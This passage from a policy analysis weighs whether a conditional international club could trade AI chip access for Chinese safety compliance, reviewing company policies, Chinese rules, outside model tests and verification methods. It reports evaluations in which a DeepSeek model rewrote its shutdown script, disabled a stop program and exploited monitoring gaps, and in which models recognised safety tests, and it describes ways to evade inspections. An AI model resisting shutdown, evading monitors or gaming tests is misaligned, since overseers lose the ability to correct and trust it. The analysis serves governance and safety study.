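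The leverage that a conditional club would need shrinks while governments wait, and chip controls may speed this up by giving China a reason to build a separate supply chain. Belfield lists this incentive among the drawbacks of restricting chips, though he notes that current controls already create it. A later section covers how far Chinese chipmakers have come.

Chinese chips can improve without weakening leverage, because foreign chips improve too. Belfield notes that chips are hard to stockpile, since each generation is out of date within a few years or even months. If the value to China of the best foreign chips rose to 300 while that of its alternatives rose to 150, access would be worth the difference, 150, which is more than at the start. Leverage falls only when China's alternatives gain more value than the best foreign chips do.

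American sales can also lower the value of access. Approved Chinese buyers can already get the H200 without any safety commitment, so a club could now offer only the advantage of a better chip over the H200.

A ban on imports would stay effective for longer, because a China that made all its own chips would still want to sell goods to members. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, members could refuse goods if any AI in their supply chain came from an uncertified country. This would be hard to enforce because customs officers cannot see which model helped to design a toy or run a factory, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products. Importing countries would also pay more for goods, and China could retaliate.

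Under the MIRI draft, the United States would accept inspectors in its data centres and halt its work on superintelligence. The draft relies on this restraint, rather than chip exports, to win China over. If China's leaders feared superintelligence, they would value the restraint as much whether their country's chips were excellent or poor. Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

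### Why China might not believe the promise

Governments restrict chip sales to China because they worry about its army, its surveillance of its citizens and its economic rivalry with their companies. Safety testing resolves none of these worries. If each worry is enough to block a sale, China gets access only when all of them are resolved. With three independent worries, each with an 80 percent chance of being resolved, the chance of access is about 51 percent, which is just enough for China to join in the example where access is worth 100. A fourth worry lowers the chance to 41 percent, and China stays out.

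Access must also last. If members have a 90 percent chance of keeping it open in any one year, they have a 59 percent chance of keeping it open for five years in a row. The 90 percent figure may be too high, since the US government changed its policy on the H200 chip within a single presidency.

Unpredictable policy does a second kind of damage, because China might get the chips without complying if a president wants the revenue or a trade deal. Beijing's decision should depend on how much compliance improves its chance of access. Suppose that chance is 0.7 if China complies and 0.3 if it does not. Compliance then adds only 0.4, which is worth 40 if access is worth 100, and that is less than the 50 China would give up by complying. China therefore has to believe both that the club will grant access if it complies and that the club will refuse access if it does not.

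Trager and colleagues suggest that members write the trade restrictions into domestic law as a condition of their own certification. Enforcement then becomes the default, and a government has to spend political capital to avoid it. Such a law can also work in China's favour if it bars trade with uncertified countries rather than naming China, because it then stops applying to China on the day China is certified, without legislators having to repeal it. But this protects China only if certification is enough to allow trade, and Trager and colleagues expect that it would not be enough for chips.

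China has some leverage of its own to make other members keep their promises. If they broke one, it could cut off rare earth exports, which gives them a reason to keep supplying chips. But every country that fears a cutoff will look for other suppliers.

### Entry by stages

In the calculation so far, China gives up everything required of it before it learns what it will get in return. The two sides could instead divide the exchange into steps. Suppose there are five, and at each one China gives up something worth 10 and then receives access worth 20. China still ends up 50 better off if the members are sincere, but if they are not, it loses only 10 because it leaves after the first step.

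If the exchange is split into steps, China should take the first step if it thinks the chance that the members are sincere is above about 17%, compared with 50% for a single exchange. If total access is worth 60, splitting the exchange lowers the threshold from 83% to 50%. Steps don't help if the offer is worth less to China than what it gives up, because China would lose a little at every step.

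Parts of the four designs could serve as steps. Scher and colleagues would start with confidence-building and transparency measures and build up to their full treaty. After those first measures, members might sell chips with limited connections, which a buyer could not easily link into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. Belfield suggests that members could export such chips to countries that would not get ordinary ones. Members might also let China use models or computing capacity kept in the members' own data centres. This remote access would address O'Keefe's concern that a state could collect shared chips or model weights, leave the agreement and keep them.

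Some chips could carry a lock that slows or stops them unless they regularly receive signed permission from abroad. Members could deliver these chips sooner, because they could later withhold that permission. China would value the chips less, because the lock would give foreigners control over hardware in its own data centres.

Staging has two weaknesses. The harm to China's security is not spread evenly over the five steps. China cannot take back what inspectors learn about how a data centre works, so the first inspection may do most of the harm. The early steps also reveal little about whether members will carry out the later ones, since members could sincerely intend to sell slow chips but never intend to sell fast ones.

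The lower tier might then become permanent. Trager and colleagues think that a global set of standards could exist alongside stricter ones among aligned states. This could work well for safety, since it would bring China under a common minimum without requiring anyone to share secrets. But if only the inner group could get the best chips, and membership depended on political alignment rather than compliance, China would have little reason to do more than the minimum.

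### Starting without China

Most of these plans would, or could, begin with a smaller group. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the certification scheme, Trager, Kreps and Harack argue that a few major players could found the organisation and use their trade rules to draw in the rest. A small group shares information more easily. It also gives its members something to fall back on if wider talks fail, and having that fallback may make a broad agreement easier to reach.

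The objection is that a club founded to deny China chips may be unable to make a believable offer of membership later. Its members will have told their voters that China must not have the chips. Their companies will have grown used to markets without Chinese competitors, and their armed forces will have planned around a Chinese disadvantage. If admission needs unanimity, any one member can block it. CoCom is not an encouraging model, because its members designed it to keep technology from the Soviet bloc and would not have admitted Moscow whatever its safety record.

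The order of steps in Belfield's timetable could weaken the offer to China, which would face tighter controls during the first three phases with no way to earn their removal. Members would first give chips unique identities and a registry, then trace who holds them, and then require security features in the hardware. They would make access conditional on the agency's safeguards only in the fourth and last phase.

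Delay also raises one of the terms and lowers another. Suppose that at its founding the club could offer access worth 100, but China put the chance of getting it at only 0.3. Each year the members earn some trust, which raises that chance, but China's own chips also improve, which makes the access worth less.

| Years after founding | Value of access | Chance of getting it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
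| 0 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 1 | 90 | 0.4 | 36 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 3 | 70 | 0.6 | 42 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.7 | 42 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |

*Illustrative figures.*

If joining costs 50, China should not join in any year, even though its trust in the members more than doubles. If cheaper inspection brought the cost down to 30, China should join after one year. Other rates of change would give different answers, but a club that plans to invite China later has to earn its trust faster than the club's offer loses value.

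Founders could improve their chances by publishing the entry conditions at the start and letting a body that no single member controls decide who meets them. They could admit another country outside the American alliance system early on, so that Beijing could see them keep a promise. They could also give China a say in the standards before it joins. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves seats on its board for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, under which China would qualify for a seat.

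Founding the club with China avoids the problem of inviting it later, but nothing can start until both governments agree. Scher and colleagues accept this condition because they estimate that an American halt without China would gain only about six months.

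## Do Chinese companies and Chinese rules already meet plausible entry conditions?

Nobody can say whether China qualifies for a conditional club until the club has written conditions, and so far none has. The nearest thing to a draft is a set of voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both American and Chinese companies signed, so it is a fairer yardstick than anything either government might write alone. The text, which appears in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight clauses. Three of its duties would belong in almost any club's rules:

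- publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025
- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep the risk below those thresholds

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. Under the Seoul terms, each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and nobody penalises a company that breaks its commitments. A club would have to add common thresholds and a penalty.

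It would also have to change the clause on transparency. Under the current clause, a company may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but should still share them with trusted parties such as its home government. A Chinese company could therefore keep its promise while telling the Chinese government everything and the US government very little.

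### The Chinese companies that signed

Beijing-based Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen. The organisers had approached others before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined by 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), three days before the Paris summit opened. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of China's strongest models, never signed.

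None of the three signatories appears to have met the deadline. In March 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese (METR, 2025). In November, the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, looked for frameworks from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba and found none (*Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025).

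Zhipu had hinted at its reasoning that summer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control but preferred not to release the plan because its models had not reached that level. The question was about a different document from the framework Zhipu had promised in Seoul, but applying the same reasoning to a framework would defeat its purpose, because a company has to set thresholds before its models reach them.

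Zhipu's conduct in August 2026 was better than its paperwork. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation.

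Zhipu released the weights on 25 August, three days early according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. A delay like this is useful because defenders can fix flaws before attackers get the model. But Zhipu chose the approximate release date before it had finished testing, whereas the Seoul commitments call for a company to state the level of risk at which it would withhold the weights for as long as necessary.

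### DeepSeek's policy

The most detailed framework from a leading Chinese developer comes from DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul. On 3 December 2026 the company published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

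DeepSeek now approves a model separately for its own online service and for open-weight release. A company can run filters that block dangerous requests on its own servers, but releasing the weights does not release the filters with them. DeepSeek will therefore turn the filters off when testing any model it plans to release openly, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. It then places the model in one of three tiers for each area of risk.

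| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety tests |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against risk red lines, strict mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier models that companies offer only as a service | The committee's approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

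According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable. This comes close to the promise made in Seoul not to deploy. The options don't include stopping development, so DeepSeek could keep training a model it had judged too dangerous to release.

The tiers also depend on what other companies do. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 60 on some test of biological knowledge, the best open-weight model scores 50 and the best closed model scores 80. The DeepSeek model falls in L2, and the committee has to approve its release. If Moonshot then publishes the weights of a model that scores 65, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is as dangerous as before.

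There is a sensible argument for this, since withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download one that is equally dangerous. But each release that clears L2 raises the bar for L2 at every company that uses the same rule, and a company with no rule can raise it too. The L3 threshold also rises whenever an American company offers a stronger model. Since Chinese models have usually trailed American ones by several months, few of DeepSeek's models may ever reach L3. Common conditions for a club would need fixed thresholds, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, alongside the moving ones.

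DeepSeek also judges its own compliance. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, product and other teams, and outside experts join only when the company invites them. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy was also only two days old on 5 December, so nobody had yet seen it applied to a major release.

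### The Chinese industry's own promises

Seventeen companies signed a separate Chinese text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), in December 2024. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud company. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, so they have made promises under both texts. Moonshot was not in this first group either.

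| Chinese clause | Closest Seoul duty | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| I. Appoint a safety leader and team, set risk baselines, manage open-source releases | Thresholds, and a process for when a model crosses them | No stated consequence for crossing a baseline; Seoul has no clause on open-source releases |
| II. Test models with expert attackers before each release or update | Risk assessment before deployment | Priority goes to uses such as education, health care, finance and law; weapons do not appear |
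| III. Protect training data and user data | None as detailed | Goes further than Seoul |
| IV. Secure the infrastructure and prepare for security incidents | Protection of unreleased model weights | Broader than Seoul, but without specific protection for weights |
| V. Disclose safety measures, abilities and limits | Public transparency | No safety framework to publish and no deadline |
| VI. Research frontier risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents | Investment in better risk assessment | Loss of control is a subject for research, with no duty to stop |

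The overlap is large, and Singer thinks the Chinese drafters took their inspiration directly from the Seoul text. The Chinese clause on open-source releases even fills a gap in that text. But the Chinese text lacks the Seoul commitment that would burden a company most. Its signatories must define a baseline for risk, but they don't promise to hold back a model that crosses it. Singer suggests that such red lines may have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to reassure its technology companies after an earlier crackdown.

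These promises may carry more weight in China than the word "voluntary" implies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance, and the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the commitments. Singer points out that recommendations and a pledge from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

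After collecting signatures, CAICT invited companies in 2026 to register their models for safety assessments in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A club could use a scheme like this to check some of its entry conditions, provided companies could not choose which models to submit.

### What Chinese law requires before a release

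Chinese developers already face a compulsory check that most countries lack. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers the main chatbots. Hundreds of services have gone through the process, and the regulator can keep unregistered services off the market.

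The check mostly concerns what the model says. A 2024 technical specification from the standards committee TC260 lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that it should refuse.

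A national standard followed in 2025. Its drafters include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, along with state institutes and universities, according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). So leading developers know this system well and helped write it.

The pass marks are too lenient for a test of catastrophic risk. If a model refuses a forbidden request 95 percent of the time, someone who rewords the request 20 times has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer, assuming each attempt is independent (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). That does little harm if the request is for an offensive joke, but one good set of instructions for making a pathogen may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A bank of questions also reveals little about loss of control, which depends on what a model does over a long task with access to tools.

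The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they appear largely to exclude companies that only do research, or that post weights on a foreign website without offering a service at home. For a club, this gap matters more than any weakness in the questions, because people outside China are most likely to encounter Chinese models as downloads.

Catastrophic risk appears in Chinese guidance, and more prominently each year. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has revised it annually. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the 2025 version said more about open-source models and catastrophic risks than the first, and recommended "establishing an AI safety assessment system". Carnegie also noted that the science of such assessments was still immature in China and elsewhere.

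TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, lists preventing loss of control among its governing principles. In the preface, TC260 warns of automated cyberattacks and of AI that has begun to speed up its own improvement, and asks whether the technology could advance beyond what humans can foresee and control. Appendices cover how to grade risks and manage AI agents. The framework also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, so TC260 does not present caution as a reason to slow down.

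None of this binds a company directly. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework was not compulsory but that regulators could judge companies against it when supervising them (陈 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*). That gives the guidance some force, since a Chinese company has good reason to care how its regulator judges it. But if a company ignored the guidance, a foreign government could not point to a rule that the company had broken.

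For now, Beijing seems to prefer TC260's annual updates to more binding law. After issuing its rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration did not rush to add others and relied on those updates to keep its influence, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Firmer rules may come, since President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

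China already has an emergency response system that could accommodate such rules. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that developers announce their dangerous-capability tests, thresholds and planned security measures in advance, then run the tests at set intervals. The results would support the system's first two phases by showing when an emergency was near. This is in substance a Seoul-style framework in which developers report to the state.

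Chinese researchers have also built many of the necessary tests. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory produced the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. According to AI45Lab, the project's own site, the framework comes with test reports on scheming, self-replication and AI research outside intended control. DeepSeek's new policy refers to the framework's red-line categories. If Beijing wanted the 2023 registration process to cover catastrophic risk, it could add these tests to a check that its regulator already runs. Under the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, auditors would assess whether the regulator has the legal power and skill to do this. China has much of that power but has not yet used it to address catastrophic risk.

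### What tests of Chinese models have found

Chinese companies publish few safety results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could find published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies averaged about 95 releases each, so many must have been minor versions that posed little danger, and the 3.6 percent figure is weaker evidence about flagship models than it seems.

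Companies that publish no safety tests may still have run them. Digitimes, relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, wrote that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks without revealing its scope or timing. Experts said that Chinese companies keep quiet about risks because the authorities watch closely for threats from AI and the companies fear damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore said that American developers have the opposite incentive, because risk reports help them to raise money. A club would have to require disclosure and also make it safe for Chinese companies.

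Outside testers have filled some of the gap. The most detailed recent study is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI downloaded the weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, ran the model on its own servers and compared it with American and other Chinese models. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June.

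| What CAISI tested | How | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, with and without the best of 30 public tricks for evading safeguards | Refused most, even with the trick |
| Help with building working attacks | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns, without an openly malicious purpose | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Automated scoring of whether and how fully the model answered | Answered less often than other Chinese models, much more often than American ones |
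| Hijacking by hidden instructions | Public attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents | Never hijacked |
| Skill at exploiting flaws in a browser component | 41 real flaws, scored by how far each attack got | 21 percent, against 38 to 57 percent for three American models |

GLM-5.2 had real safeguards, but users could easily get around them by not mentioning a harmful intent. It was also worse at hacking than the American models in the comparison, which lowers the immediate danger but doesn't improve its safeguards. Zhipu reported no results of its own on safeguards, hijacking or hacking ability.

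CAISI tested the American models with the filters that their developers use in their public services, but it tested GLM-5.2 from the bare weights, without any filters that Zhipu may add on its own servers. That is the right test for anyone who downloads the model, and even a lenient one, because a user can remove the refusals altogether. The results might look better for customers of Zhipu's online service. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which administers the controls on chip exports to China. Nothing suggests that CAISI distorted its results, and several of them are favorable to GLM-5.2, but Beijing is very unlikely to accept it as the sole judge of who may join a club.

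Moonshot's Kimi K3 was also less dangerous than the strongest American models because it was less capable. In the joint British and American test, it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In the browser test, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws, according to UK AISI / CAISI.

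DeepSeek's record shows some improvement. In 2025 CAISI found that the company's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from its task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). A year later a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones. But the model could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit gaps in its monitoring, and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

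ChinaTechNews reports figures from a Concordia AI evaluation that may be the same one, though it dates the work about a month later. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them. Those guardrails run on DeepSeek's servers and don't come with the downloaded weights, so the 40 percent figure is the relevant one for an open release. Because these results come from a Chinese organisation, concern about DeepSeek would be hard to dismiss as American politics.

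These tests may all become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well only when it identifies a likely test could pass a club's entry test and then misbehave in use, whichever country it came from.

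### The same conditions applied to American companies

American developers have much better written policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia had all published a framework by March 2025. Meta's framework has three risk levels, at which the company releases a model, withholds it or stops developing it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). xAI's thresholds include numbers of expected deaths and amounts of economic damage, but the institute found no formal process there for identifying risks. It also noted that Anthropic's policy did not specify how the company would look for entirely new kinds of danger before deployment.

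A published framework can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks using 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, on how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. A club could use similar criteria to score DeepSeek's and Meta's policies on the same scale, which would be fairer than only checking whether each company has a framework.

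American companies fall furthest short on the promise to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic, which signed in Seoul, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement cited that decision in November when they called the company unsafe. The Seoul text has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on, so Anthropic's policy would be hard to reconcile with that clause if a club adopted it word for word and enforced it.

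Anthropic's change of policy is also an argument for a club. A company that will not stop alone may agree to stop if an enforced common rule makes its competitors stop too. Nordhaus's climate model has the same structure, with countries in place of companies. But the argument works only if the rule covers the competitors the company fears, and for an American developer those include Chinese companies.

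Developers have sometimes been more cautious than their written promises. OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards, according to 刘. No comparable halt in training by a Chinese developer is publicly known, but these companies disclose so little that one could have gone unnoticed. The public examples from China, Zhipu's delay and DeepSeek's new tiers, concern the release of models.

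American and Chinese companies have made different choices about open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws, whereas Zhipu restricted GLM-5.3 for less than two weeks and then let anyone download it, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out. A permanent restriction is the stronger safeguard, but it also benefits companies that sell access. A Chinese developer could therefore fairly suspect that a club's rule against open weights protected American profits as well as the public.

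American rules are patchier than the companies' documents. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Leading companies have agreed to let federal testers examine their models before release for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Those tests address the right dangers but are voluntary, whereas China's mandatory registration process was designed for other dangers.

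*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the World Internet Conference report cited earlier (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), recommends dangerous-capability tests and thresholds before deployment for risks that could be widespread and irreversible. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Huawei contributed to it, though it does not represent their companies' positions. The project also assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026, and fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents or for controlling the deployment of risky systems. A club that required both incident reporting and deployment controls from the start would exclude most of its likely members as well as China.

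The conditions in the table below therefore work better as targets with deadlines than as an immediate test. "Met" means the largest developers, or the state, have done what the condition asks. "Partly met" means only some have done it, or the rule leaves a large gap.

| Condition | Chinese side | American side |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Partly met: DeepSeek has a policy summary; Zhipu and Alibaba had nothing public in November 2025 | Met |
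| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Partly met: DeepSeek has red lines, but its tiers move with rivals' models | Partly met: thresholds exist but differ from company to company |
| Withhold a model that crosses a threshold | Partly met: DeepSeek's policy allows for it, and three others promised it in Seoul | Partly met: promised in frameworks such as Meta's, with no common standard |
| Stop developing such a model | Unmet in practice: three companies promised it in Seoul, without a known framework to apply it | Partly met: Meta has a stop level, but Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge |
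| Publish safety results by launch | Unmet: nine of 857 releases | Partly met: OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk reports regularly |
| Submit models to state tests for catastrophic risks | Unmet: compulsory tests mainly concern content | Partly met: federal tests by agreement |
| Make catastrophic-risk duties binding in law | Unmet: the national framework is guidance | Partly met: California's law |
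| Have safeguards that hold up in outside tests | Partly met: GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking but helped to build attacks | Partly met: stronger on biology questions, but models can recognise tests |

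## Could China's compliance be checked without giving it technology?

Outsiders can check some of a club's conditions using public material. They can see whether a company has published a safety framework, and they can test open-weight Chinese models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. It is harder to check where a country's large clusters of AI chips are, what those clusters compute, how companies tested their models, and whether anyone is keeping a stronger model unreleased.

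*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts the available methods by how much a suspected country has to allow. Satellites need no permission, inspectors need access to the building, and some checks work only with special hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add methods that rely on people who work on AI, such as whistleblowing, interviews and espionage. They expect that states could start using these methods soonest, and that cheats could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that many of the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature.

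| Method | What it can check | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | In use |
| Visits by inspectors | Chips at declared sites | Ready, but labour-intensive |
| Location reports from chips | Where each chip is | Prototype on Nvidia's H100; Nvidia is developing its own version |
| Taps on network cables | What a declared cluster does | Design stage |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Whether the developer described it truthfully | Needs research |
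| Counters built into chips | How much computation a chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
| Tests in a sealed computing environment | Safety results | Early demonstrations |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | All four things | Could start soon; reliability unknown |
| National intelligence | All four things | In use; hard for others to confirm |

### Finding the clusters

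A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server at a known place sends a challenge that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

greatest possible distance = (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to reply to a server, it should be within about 1,000 kilometres of that server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A cheat could send the reply by a roundabout route to make the chip's position less certain, use an unusually fast private line to make it seem closer, or take over the server. The method also works only on chips whose maker installs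 the software. As China uses more of its own chips, its chipmakers would have to add the software, and other members would have to trust their version.

A simpler check is to ask a chip's owner to present it, identifying the chip by its serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby American embassy or trade office, though a club would presumably use its own office. If a company had secretly moved 2 percent of its registered chips elsewhere, requests for 150 chips chosen at random would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰).

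Neither check finds unregistered chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies cooling equipment as the best clue to a hidden data centre, though it becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. One image classifier the paper cites recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

The table combines their findings with a calculation of how long a hidden site would take to train a model of a given size.

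| Hidden chips (equivalent to H100s) | Power | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 4 weeks | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers too large for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
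| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |

*Times assume that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that.*

A site that looks like a hotel from above could reach 10^24 operations in a month, so the MIRI draft's ban and Trager and colleagues' licensing rule cannot be enforced by satellite. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their ban at 10^27 operations. A violator would need an enormous site to reach that within a year, so a club that wants rules it can check has reason to prefer the higher limit.

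The advantage of a high limit shrinks over time, though. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today will take about 10^26 in two years. Adapting an existing model takes even less computation, typically under 1 percent of the amount used to train it, according to Ansari.

Even large sites might escape notice if a government worked hard to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that around a million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips made so far would still be unaccounted for after a thorough search of records. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips, although the missing chips are probably spread among many owners.

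### One inspection, step by step

Suppose China has joined a club and declared a cluster of 20,000 chips. A Chinese company is training a model on it and says the run will stay below the club's limit and use no data on dangerous pathogens.

Inspectors begin with a count, for which the operator sends them a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will show them round. The inspectors then pick racks at random and compare the labels with the list. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors therefore also need to check people's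 identities, switch the machines on and confirm that a sample of chips are genuine with a test that uses the chips' secret keys.

Next they check what the chips are doing, where the company has most to protect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The tap turns the passing data into hashes, short strings of digits that act as fingerprints. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it.

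The inspectors receive only hashes of the data, which stays with the company. A glass splitter copies everything sent to the inspectors back to the company, so the company can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The tap is simple, and neither side has to trust a chip the other made. China would learn nothing from it about how to build a better AI chip or model.

Weeks later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, a working draft from MIRI) proposes that the company feed the data into a sealed group of computers inside its own building. If the data do not produce the recorded hashes, the company fails the check.

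The computers then repeat the work. For a training run, they could start from one saved snapshot of the model, train it on the declared data and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. Each side uses its own machine, and no result leaves the room until the two machines' results match. The inspectors learn whether the sample passed and, if it didn't, which records look suspicious. The model's weights, the training data and the code stay in the room.

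A modest sample can reveal a lot. If a share *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random,

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

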